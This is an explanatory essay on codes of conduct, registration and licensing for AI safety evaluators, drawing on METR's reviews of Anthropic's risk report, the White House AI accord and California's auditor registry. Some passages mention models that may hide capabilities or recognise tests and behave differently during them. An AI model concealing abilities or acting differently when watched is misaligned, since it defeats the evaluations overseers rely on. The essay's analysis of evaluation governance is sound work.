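# Professional codes and peer enforcement for AI safety evaluators and policy analysts

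## Who evaluates AI systems, who relies on them, and why the work is hard to check

An AI safety evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system, or a developer's safety practices, and reports a judgement. Some evaluators test models directly, for instance to see whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others examine the controls a company applies to its models and the company's reasons for calling the remaining risk acceptable. AI policy analysts assess risks, forecast what AI will be able to do, study proposed rules, and advise governments, companies or the public.

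Most people who act on the judgements of AI evaluators and policy analysts cannot check them. Law, medicine and accounting face a similar difficulty and address it mainly through professional codes. These are written duties that members of an occupation accept beyond what their contracts require, and fellow members do much of the enforcing. AI evaluators and policy analysts have little in the way of codes or peer enforcement so far, although California now has a law, AB 1405, on registering AI auditors.

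### One evaluation, from contract to report

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a long assessment of the dangers its own models posed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) and the risk that AI will speed up AI research, among other risks. The company concluded that catastrophic risk was low, but it also listed reasons for doubt, including that the models might have stronger hidden capabilities, or detect tests more often, than it believed.

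Anthropic engaged METR, an outside evaluation group, to review parts of the report, on terms that changed from one review to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. It found that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and that the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

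*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in mid-October. An outsider with this kind of standing access is an embedded evaluator. On 5 November METR published what it called a high-access study of how far AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for the study and kept the right to redact any of it, while METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states the main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence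 it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

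METR's deeper access for the November study probably improved its judgement, but it also made the published report harder to check. The October review was based on one document, and readers can see everything METR chose to write. METR saw far more for the November study, but most of the best evidence is missing from the published report.

Other developers set different terms for outside assessors. OpenAI's published principles include time for the company to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1 (December 2025), on the minimum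 conditions for an independent evaluation.

### Clients, relying parties and degrees of independence

The client commissions an evaluation and usually pays for it. In the METR case, the client was Anthropic, the company under review. A relying party is anyone who acts on the judgement without having commissioned it, such as a regulator deciding whether to intervene, a hospital choosing a model, an insurer setting a premium, or a citizen deciding how worried to be. Relying parties did not choose METR, cannot ask to see the redacted evidence, and have no contract to enforce if the work is poor.

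The client's interests only partly overlap with those of other people who rely on the evaluation. A developer may want a strict evaluator to find its mistakes and, at the same time, a lenient one to reassure its customers.

Evaluations also differ in how independent the evaluator is of the developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* is a first-party evaluation, because the developer judged itself. METR's reviews are second-party evaluations, done by an outsider under an agreement with the developer. In a third-party evaluation, the outsider has no such agreement. Many writers call every outside evaluation "third-party", which obscures whether the evaluator had an agreement with the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses the term for assessments that developers commission. Some of these confirm the developer's own tests, for example by running them again, and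 some apply different methods to the same safety claim. The Forum also includes cases where outsiders are more like contractors than judges, because a developer that lacks expertise or staff hires them to design a test or help during a busy period.

Evaluators who keep their distance from the organizations they evaluate give up some access. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026), a review of published AI audits, describes audits done with and without the organization's cooperation. In one, researchers scored three British police forces on what they had disclosed about their facial recognition trials, which outsiders can do without anyone's permission. In another, academics auditing the hiring platform Pymetrics cooperated with the company to get information, but limited the audit to a single product because they could not get the access they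 needed to cover more.

The same review suggests that the word "audit" rarely implies an independent auditor. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 that examined how an AI system's parts fit together with one another, with other systems or with their surroundings. They compared these with aerospace audits, where an independent outsider follows a set standard and must first complete required training. Most of the 58 had no external, independent auditor. More than half did not specify an auditor's role, nearly three-quarters relied on internal auditing, and fewer than one in twenty referred to an established standard or certification.

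The review's search dates from November 2024, before the engagements described above, and covered mainly academic databases. About two-thirds of the documents propose a way of auditing rather than report an audit that someone carried out. The review is therefore better evidence of how researchers use the word "audit" than of the share of commercial evaluations that lack independence. It is still a useful warning for a relying party, because a document with "audit" in its title may describe a company's engineers checking their own work.

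### Why the judgement is hard to check

Economists call services of this kind credence goods, meaning that the buyer cannot judge their quality even after receiving them. Economists already distinguished qualities that a buyer can inspect before purchase, such as the colour of a coat, from qualities that the buyer learns through use, such as the taste of tinned fish. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third category, qualities that stay hidden even after use. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels much the same afterwards whether the organ was diseased or healthy, and so never learns whether the operation was necessary.

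Ten years earlier, Kenneth Arrow had studied the same difficulty in medicine, in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*. Illness is unpredictable, the result of treatment is uncertain, and the doctor knows far more than the patient about what it can do. An ordinary market works badly under these conditions because the patient cannot compare what is on offer. Arrow argued that other institutions develop to compensate. Society expects doctors to put the patient's welfare before their own income, and it restricts entry to the profession through licensing.

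An AI safety judgement is a credence good for several reasons, the most obvious of which is confidentiality. Jurkovic and colleagues read examples that Anthropic had left out of its public *Risk Report*, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake.

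Evaluation methods are also unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that frontier testing has no technical standards, that results are therefore hard to compare, and that few organisations can do the work. It notes that a model's score may shift with minor changes in the wording of a question, and that a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles rather than at real attacks. Two competent evaluators could test the same model and disagree, and a party relying on their results could not tell whose method was at fault.

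Evaluators also get little feedback on their mistakes. A bridge inspector who passes bad bridges will eventually see one collapse, but the harms that AI evaluators look for are rare or delayed. Suppose a lax evaluator clears ten dangerous models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. The chance of no disaster in the first year is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so the lax evaluator's record for that year will very likely look as clean as a careful evaluator's.

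Finally, a finding of "no danger" can come from a safe model or from a weak test. Developers accept this point. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns readers that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". A little probability shows how much is at stake. Let *p* be the chance, before any testing, that a model has some dangerous capability, and let *s* be the test's sensitivity, meaning the chance that the test reveals the capability if the model has it. Assume that the test never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous anyway is

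*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

If the chance that a model has a dangerous capability is *p* = 20% before testing, a clean result from a sensitive test (*s* = 90%) lowers that chance to about 2%, but one from a weak test (*s* = 30%) lowers it only to about 15%. The evaluator can publish the same sentence, "we found no dangerous capability", in both cases. Readers cannot observe *s*, and the evaluator may not know it either, because measuring it properly requires models already known to have the capability. Sensitivity falls further if the model recognises the test and behaves differently during it. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws that reviewers find in safety arguments.

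AI evaluation differs from medicine in who knows the most. A patient buys care while knowing less than the doctor, but a developer that commissions an evaluation usually knows more about its model than the evaluator does, and the evaluator knows more than the people relying on the evaluation. Accounting is the closer precedent on questions of payment and independence, because a company hires its own financial auditor and investors depend on the result. A patient who distrusts a doctor can find another one, but investors and citizens cannot easily replace an auditor that someone else hired.

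Policy analysts also sell a credence good. Nobody can score a forecast about 2035 today, and if a government rejects a law on an analyst's advice, its effects can never be observed.

### What a profession adds

The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), described professions roughly as exclusive occupational groups that apply abstract knowledge to particular cases. AI evaluators already have abstract knowledge, although they disagree about much of it. But they are not an exclusive group, so they don't have the power to tell a colleague to stop.

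Professional enforcement has several parts. A written code sets out what members owe to clients and to everyone else. Entry rules determine who may use the title or do the work. Conflict rules cover ties that could bias a member's judgement, such as shares in the company under review or the hope of a job there. Payment rules cover who chooses and pays the practitioner. Other practitioners or a regulator review finished work, and members who breach the code face sanctions ranging from a reprimand to the loss of the right to practise. These parts depend on one another. For example, a disciplinary body has little to act on if it never sees finished work, and a ban has little force if anyone may practise without permission.

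### Demand in late 2026

Lawmakers in California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits but are still learning about the pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Some proposals would have private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, certify models against specific claims. Others would create a single testing institution, or a government office that approves systems before release. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which sets out these options, warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

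The most prominent commitment is American and voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. By the account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the signatories agreed on four layers of protection:

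- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the teams and receives the auditors' reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no mechanism for enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

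The accord does not define a qualified assessor, set a test of independence or include a rule for conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. One of them might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Her proposed remedies (minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent quality review, accreditation where appropriate) would suit firms like hers, so they deserve close scrutiny. The gap is easy to confirm because the accord is only two pages long, including a page of signatures.

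On 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the six companies. Each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for having minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

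## Written codes of conduct

The White House accord does not settle what an external auditor owes to the company that hires it or to others who rely on its findings. Older professions set out such duties in written codes. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has one for accountants, and the American Medical Association (AMA) has one for doctors. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules for lawyers, and each state adopts its own version.

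### What the older codes require

On most everyday duties the three codes are close.

| | Accountants | Lawyers | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Keep learning throughout a career; consult or refer when a job exceeds one's ability | Bring the knowledge, skill and preparation that the matter needs | Give competent care, keep studying, consult others when needed |
| Candour | Never knowingly misrepresent facts or give up one's own judgement to others | Make no knowingly false statement of material fact to outsiders | Be honest in all professional dealings |
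| Confidentiality | Keep client information secret without consent, with exceptions such as legal orders | Keep it secret without consent, with exceptions such as preventing death | Protect confidences within the law; may warn people who can prevent serious harm |
| Duty to the public | Serve everyone who relies on the work | Improve the law and access to it | Support public health |
| Who comes first | The public | The client, within the law | The patient under care |

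Membership of the AICPA is voluntary, so its code alone binds only those who join. State regulators can extend its requirements to other accountants. A rule of the Arkansas Department of Labor (2026), worded almost identically to the AICPA's code, requires licensed accountants to maintain objectivity and integrity and stay free of conflicts of interest. State courts similarly bind lawyers by adopting the Model Rules, which makes a breach grounds for disciplinary proceedings. The AMA can discipline its members, but state medical boards decide who may practise.

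States also vary the content of their rules. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* allow a lawyer to reveal a client's information to prevent death or serious injury that is "reasonably certain to occur". North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* requires the lawyer to reveal it. The comment to Minnesota's rule, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, counts harm as reasonably certain if it is imminent or if there is a present and substantial threat that it will occur later.

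Few findings about AI models would meet that test. If an evaluator put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, most people would want to know, but the harm would be far from reasonably certain. A code for evaluators would need a threshold that depends on the size of the harm as well as its likelihood.

### Whose interest comes first

The codes differ most on whose interest comes first in a conflict. As advocates, lawyers argue zealously for their clients. The ABA justifies this on the grounds that when the other side also has a good lawyer, each lawyer can press a client's case and still assume that justice is being done. A doctor caring for a patient must put responsibility to that patient first. Accountants put the public first, and the AICPA's definition of the public includes lenders, governments, investors and the clients themselves.

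In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court refused to give auditors' tax working papers the kind of protection that lawyers' papers have. It reasoned that a lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, while an auditor is a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public.

An AI evaluator whose client is the developer under review is in the auditor's position. Nobody argues the other side before a judge, so an evaluator who advocated for the client would mislead people. The doctor's rule also fits badly, because it works only when the person who hires the doctor is the one bad care would hurt, as is usually the case in medicine. The AMA adjusts the rule when they are different people, so a doctor who examines someone for an employer or insurer must disclose that relationship and assess the person independently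 and objectively.

Putting the public first still leaves hard cases. The AICPA tells its members that they serve their clients best by meeting their responsibility to the public. That may be true over a career, but it does little to help a small evaluation group that is about to lose its largest contract. The public's interest is also harder to identify in AI evaluation than in accounting. Nearly all investors want accurate accounts, and these are rarely dangerous to publish, but an evaluator who finds that a model gives useful help with a pathogen may serve the public by withholding the details.

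The lawyers' case for secrecy also applies in part to evaluators. The ABA reasons that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so to obey the law, when they know that it will stay private. Most developers can still refuse an outside evaluation, and they will probably show more to evaluators who keep confidences. A sensible rule would put the public first by barring clients from altering or suppressing the conclusion, while protecting their secrets in the supporting detail.

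Current practice is closer to the lawyers' rules. A lawyer may evaluate a client's affairs for an outsider's use, such as to confirm that a seller owns a property. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 2.3 Evaluation for Use by Third Persons*, the lawyer must first get the client's informed consent if the evaluation is likely to do the client material harm. Anthropic had much the same power through its right to veto METR's October review. A company listed on a US stock exchange can't veto its auditor's report, because it must file the report with its annual accounts.

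### Codes written for AI

In January 2019 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, adopted a code of conduct adapted from that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a larger computing society. The public good is paramount in the code. Under its clause on evaluation, AI professionals have a special responsibility to give objective, credible evaluations to employers, clients, users and the public, and must report to "appropriate parties" anything that might result in major risk. They should frequently reassess, or keep out of use, any system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict, which, read literally, includes every frontier model.

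The confidentiality clause in the AAAI's code lets members disclose a secret only if it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, and then only to the appropriate authorities. A dangerous model built without breaking any rule seems to fall outside this exception. But a different clause allows whistleblowing when leaders do not act on a risk, and an evaluator under contract would struggle to know which clause prevails. The code addresses all AI professionals, but the AAAI can discipline only its members, and its harshest penalty is expulsion, which does not stop someone from evaluating models.

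*ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics* (Bucheli) sets out far more specific duties. ForHumanity is an American charity that writes audit criteria for AI systems and certifies people to apply them. Its auditors must put humanity ahead of their employers and the companies they audit. They may not falsely certify or deny a company's compliance, or accept a fee that depends on the company passing the audit. If a company tries to coerce them, they must report it to their own firm's compliance officer and to ForHumanity's ethics committee, and they should be ready to lose the company's business.

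The code also covers what to do about colleagues. An auditor who sees another break the code should point to the passage in question and help to put the matter right. If that is impossible, the colleague gets a few days to confess to the ethics committee before the auditor reports them. The committee has at least five members, including two or more from the board, and the executive director may not sit on it. It can call witnesses, decides by majority, and can choose any of these penalties for an individual:

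- a verbal or written warning
- public censure, with a plan for remediation
- temporary suspension with automatic reinstatement
- suspension until the auditor applies for reinstatement
- a permanent bar, which goes to the board for confirmation

ForHumanity publishes its sanctions and can suspend or bar firms that license its materials. A bar on a firm also applies to its directors and officers. The 2022 text refers readers to sections 6.4 and 6.5 for the review process, but it ends at section 5. ForHumanity promises annual updates on its *Code of Ethics* page, so a later version may have fixed this.

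More seriously, a barred auditor loses only the ForHumanity credential and can still evaluate AI systems. The code also suits audits against fixed criteria, where a false certificate is fairly easy to identify. Frontier evaluators have few such criteria, so a colleague would find it much harder to prove that one of them had understated a risk. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which also aims to promote standards and certify good practice, likewise has no authority over auditors who never join.

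The British government wants a code for the whole occupation, which it calls AI assurance. In September 2025 its science and technology ministry, DSIT, published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which promised a consortium that would develop a voluntary code of ethics in its first year. The consortium launched in June 2026 (techUK, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it, and the other founding members include the national accreditation service, the national standards body and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the code and a registration process among the first year's outputs, and says practitioners will probably show that they follow the code through a professional register.

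Work on the code was under way in September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), but the field still had no professional body to uphold standards. On 30 November, Buckley (2026), in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, described the consortium as still developing the profession and mentioned no finished code. The code is not late, since the consortium's first year runs to about June 2027. The published plans name no penalty for a breach. The worst penalty under a voluntary code would presumably be removal from the register, which would affect an evaluator's work only if clients insisted on registered evaluators.

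Codes of conduct are popular. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 UK adults, 75% said they would trust an IT professional more if that person were on a public register and accountable to a code, according to the Engineering Council's *Industry news*. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that four in five BCS members want recognised ethical training or certification for AI, though BCS already runs professional registers and would gain from another. The YouGov result is also a reason for caution, because if a code raises trust by itself, an empty code will raise it too, and buyers of a credence good won't be able to tell the difference.

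### One finding under three codes

Suppose an evaluator drafts this sentence about a developer's model: "The model broke into our test network in 6 of 40 attempts, and we cannot rule out that it could do the same to real companies." The developer asks for a softer version: "The model showed limited hacking ability in a simulated setting." The developer points out that two of the six successes exploited a bug in the test, and says the number of attempts is confidential.

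Part of this request is legitimate under any code. If the bug is real, the evaluator should correct the count. The softer sentence is a harder case because it drops the warning about real companies.

Under the AICPA's code, whether an evaluator may change wording that a developer disputes depends on the evaluator's reason. The code allows for honest mistakes and differences of opinion, so an evaluator may revise a sentence if the developer's argument has persuaded them. An evaluator who revises it to keep the client has subordinated their judgement, and no safeguard, such as a second reviewer, makes that acceptable. If the two sides cannot agree, the evaluator should consider consulting colleagues, recording the dispute and, in the end, leaving the job, because staying would probably mean breaking a rule. An evaluator who leaves is still not free to publish, because the duty of candour does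 not override client confidentiality.

A lawyer would need the client's consent before giving outsiders a report likely to harm the client, so the developer, as the client, could block the whole document. The developer could also exclude some subjects from the start, although the report should then describe any exclusion that matters. The lawyer may never knowingly make a false statement of material fact, but the lawyers' rules might allow "limited hacking ability" because the phrase is vague enough to be arguably true.

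ForHumanity's auditors may not make misleading assertions, even if they are true, so the softer sentence requested by the developer would probably breach this rule. Auditors should hear the developer out in good faith. If the request turns into coercion, they must report it to the ethics committee. Someone outside the contract would then know of the dispute, though the committee keeps its proceedings confidential.

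A regulator or customer would not normally see the original sentence under any of the three codes. An evaluator who refuses to sign a misleading report keeps it from appearing, but the people who would have relied on it may never learn that it existed. A code for AI evaluators could require them to disclose that an evaluation ended without an agreed report. METR kept a similar right by contract for its November study, which allowed it to say that Anthropic had redacted material.

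### Whether codes change conduct

The ABA expects lawyers to follow its rules mainly because they understand and accept them, then because of peer and public opinion, and last because of disciplinary proceedings. The experiments below test whether words have an effect without colleagues or a disciplinary body to enforce them.

Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the ACM's code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision. They explicitly told some participants to consider the code and found no effect on their decisions compared with those of a control group.

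The study is decent evidence that showing people a general code does little, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If 168 people are split evenly into two groups and asked a yes-or-no question, the comparison will reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so participants didn't risk losing a client.

Janis Zickfeld and colleagues ran a far larger experiment on honesty oaths, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025). In it, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a game in which they reported income and paid tax on it, and could keep more money by lying. Most first took one of 21 oaths, and a comparison group took none. Ten oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. Neither experts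 nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best.

The size of this study matters because research on honesty pledges has a poor record. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people cheated less when they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Later experiments did not reproduce the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 over evidence of fabricated data.

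The oaths in Zickfeld's experiment were short, and people took them just before they had a chance to lie. That is a reason to have evaluators sign a specific statement with each report, for instance that nobody outside the team changed its conclusions, rather than make a general promise once, as in the Dutch bankers' oath. But players in the experiment's tax game knew their true income, whereas an evaluator under pressure may sincerely come to believe the softer wording, which an oath against lying would not prevent.

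### Mittelstadt's objection

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt gave a more basic reason for doubt in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and these had come to resemble the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that the resemblance was misleading, because principles work in medicine thanks to four things that AI development lacks: common aims and a duty to act for patients, a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. He was writing about the people who build AI systems, and evaluators differ from them in some of these respects.

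Evaluators do best on common aims. Developers work for companies that want to sell products, sometimes at the expense of users' interests. Evaluators at least share the aim of reaching an accurate judgement, even when they disagree about how dangerous AI is. But they lack a corresponding duty to the public, since their contracts are usually with developers. Accountants are also paid by the companies they examine, and the law still gave them a public duty, so this gap does not look permanent.

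AI safety evaluators have less professional history to draw on than developers do. METR began work in 2022 as part of another organisation, and the British government founded the first national AI safety institute in 2023. A field this young has few settled habits and few senior members whose disapproval could end a career. Evaluators can borrow norms from financial auditing or security testing, but these have less force than norms their colleagues have seen enforced.

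The lack of proven methods is the most serious of the four for evaluators, because they sell their methods. A code can require competence, but a disciplinary committee cannot easily punish incompetence while experts still disagree about how to test for a dangerous capability. It could enforce narrower duties, such as describing the test, reporting failed runs and stating how likely the test was to miss the danger. Lawyers' discipline is a useful example, because it judges conduct on the facts as they stood at the time and allows for lawyers often acting on incomplete evidence. Under the same approach, an evaluator who honestly reported a weak test would not be disciplined even if the AI model later proved dangerous.

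Accountability is also mostly missing, but governments can create it, and Mittelstadt himself proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI. Evaluators would be easier to license because there are far fewer of them. The history of medicine also suggests that a profession can adopt a code before it has proven methods or legal accountability. The AMA adopted its first code in 1847, when doctors had few treatments that worked and many American states had repealed their licensing laws. States brought licensing back over the following decades. Until then, other doctors could shun a colleague who ignored the code but could not take away his right to treat patients.

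## Registration, certification and licensing

Occupations control entry in several ways, which differ in how much a member stands to lose. Registration puts a practitioner on an official list, with or without a test of competence. In certification, a body states that a person is competent, but people without a certificate may still do the work. Licensing makes it illegal to practise without permission, which the authority can withdraw. When American states restored medical licensing, for example, doctors who broke the profession's rules could lose the right to treat patients. In accreditation, the equivalent for organisations, a recognised body confirms that a firm or laboratory is competent to evaluate or certify.

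### How control of entry is meant to work

Entry rules are supposed to keep out people who cannot do the work and give those admitted something to lose. The threat of losing a licence deters misconduct more when the licence adds more to an evaluator's income. As a rough illustration, suppose it adds $50,000 a year over a 20-year career. At a 5% discount rate, that is worth about $620,000 today. If a dishonest report carries a 10% chance of losing the licence, the expected loss is about $62,000, enough to outweigh most favours a client could offer. If the licence adds only $5,000 a year, because most of the evaluator's work does not require it, the expected loss falls to about $6,200.

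Hayne Leland made the classic economic case for screening in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). He built on George Akerlof's analysis of used cars, in which buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad ones will pay only what average quality is worth. That price is too low for the best sellers, so they leave. Average quality then drops, which lowers the price and drives out more good sellers.

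An invented example shows how a minimum standard can stop this. Let evaluators' quality *q* run evenly from 0 to 100. In the time one evaluation takes, an evaluator of quality *q* could earn *q* thousand dollars elsewhere, and the evaluation is worth 1.5*q* thousand to a buyer, so every evaluation is worth doing. At a price *P*, however, only evaluators with *q* below *P* will work. Their average quality is *P*/2, so buyers will pay only 0.75*P*. No positive price is stable, and the market collapses. Now bar everyone below a minimum quality *L*. The average quality of those who work becomes (*L* + *P*)/2, and the price settles where

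*P* = 0.75(*L* + *P*), which gives *P* = 3*L*

With a minimum quality of 20, the price is 60 and evaluators of quality 20 to 60 find work. With a minimum of about 33, the price reaches 100 and everyone above the minimum works. Raising the standard further only removes useful evaluators. At a minimum of 80, the total benefit is about 60% lower than at 33, but an evaluator of quality 90 is better off because the price has risen from 100 to 135. Leland similarly warned, based on his own model, that a profession that sets its own standard may set it too high or too low, but is more likely to set it too high.

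Leland's argument depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI evaluation. The first is that buyers want quality but cannot see it, whereas a developer that buys an evaluation may be content with a weak one. The second is that the authority can recognise quality when it admits practitioners, but experts still disagree about what makes a good test of a frontier model.

### What licensing does to pay and quality

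Licensing tends to raise pay. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger surveyed American workers for *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013) and found that 29% needed a government licence for their job. These workers earned about 18% more than comparable workers without one, though some of that gap may come from differences between workers that the survey did not measure.

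Kleiner and Evan Soltas reduced this problem in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023) by comparing occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages and cut employment. It also reduced the occupation's surplus, the value to workers and customers beyond its costs, by about 12%. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed work, which offset about 80% of the rise in prices.

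Gains in quality are harder to find. A 2015 White House review found that only two of 12 studies linked stricter licensing to better quality. Kleiner and colleagues later found that state rules requiring a doctor's involvement in nurse practitioners' work raised the price of a child's check-up by 3–16%, with no detectable effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices and less competition in an online marketplace for home repairs, but not with greater customer satisfaction.

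American laws of 1900–1940 that required midwives to hold licences are one exception. Mark Anderson and colleagues estimated that these laws cut maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Many midwives then had no formal training, so even modest requirements excluded some dangerous practice.

The midwife study is more relevant to AI evaluators than the one on home repairs, because it measured deaths rather than customer ratings, which are a poor measure of a credence good. Deaths in childbirth are frequent enough that researchers could compare them before and after a licensing law. Nobody can yet do the same for AI catastrophes. Licensing AI evaluators might therefore improve their work without the data showing it, or it might just as easily only raise their fees.

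Entry exams can also fail to test character. In June 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the accounting firm EY $100 million, its largest penalty against an audit firm. EY admitted that 49 of its audit staff had sent or received answer keys to ethics exams that accountants must pass for a licence. Hundreds more had cheated on continuing education courses, and a significant number knew of cheating and did not report it. In 2019, when the SEC asked about cheating, EY gave the impression that it had no current problem, although an employee had just reported one.

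The EY case is strong evidence against relying on a written ethics exam. It should also lower expectations of peer reporting, since those involved were trained auditors working under a detailed code. It does not show that accountants' licences are worthless, because one reason EY could be given a large penalty was that a regulator had authority over it.

### Voluntary credentials and accreditation

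The Canadian Evaluation Society has tried the mildest form of entry control in a field that resembles AI evaluation. Its members judge whether public programmes work, often for the organisations that run them. Since 2010 they have been able to apply for the title of Credentialed Evaluator. Applicants need a graduate-level qualification and two years' experience, and must show most of the competencies in each section of the society's list. Experienced evaluators assess the applications, and title holders must keep up their training.

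The credential shows that a field can agree on a list of skills before it agrees on methods. But only a minority of the society's members hold this voluntary title, and anyone may evaluate a programme without it, so it is better at encouraging training than at deterring misconduct.

AI assurance may not be ready even for a credential of this kind. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) drew on 15 interviews to examine whether the field should become a profession. It presented professional status as one possible support for good assurance in a field that still lacked agreed standards. Without such standards, a certifying body has trouble deciding what to test. Fifteen interviews can reveal such obstacles but cannot measure whether certification would improve anyone's work.

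*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a programme to accredit auditing organisations. They want outsiders to verify developers' safety and security claims, using deep, secure access. They define four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit gives, ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage runs an institute that promotes such audits, so he has a stake in the proposal.

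Accrediting organisations has practical advantages over certifying individuals. A frontier evaluation needs biologists, security specialists, machine learning engineers and people who can read a safety argument, and few people have all of these skills. An accreditor can also inspect things that belong to the organisation, such as its computer security, record keeping and rules on who signs a report. But if accreditation is the only control, individuals may escape the consequences of bad work, because staff of a disgraced firm can move to another.

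Chinmayi Sharma's law review article *AI's Hippocratic Oath* proposes applying entry control much earlier, by requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. Licensed engineers would develop technical standards for each field and police one another. Sharma mainly argues that engineers now answer to companies that seek profit, and that regulators lack the speed and expertise to correct bad engineering after the fact. A licence would give engineers a duty that overrides their employer's orders, and so a reason to refuse bad orders.

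Ordinary engineering is a less encouraging precedent. American states license engineers, but most states exempt those who design products at manufacturing companies, and most engineers never get a licence. It would also be hard to decide which of the hundreds of people who work on a model count as building it. Licensing fits evaluation better, because the requirement can apply to whoever signs the report. A licence would also give evaluators a reason to refuse orders, but only if losing it would be worse for them than refusing.

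### California's registry of AI auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". The act calls this registration, but it is effectively a licence because unregistered work is banned and auditors can be struck off, although unlike most licences it requires no proof of competence.

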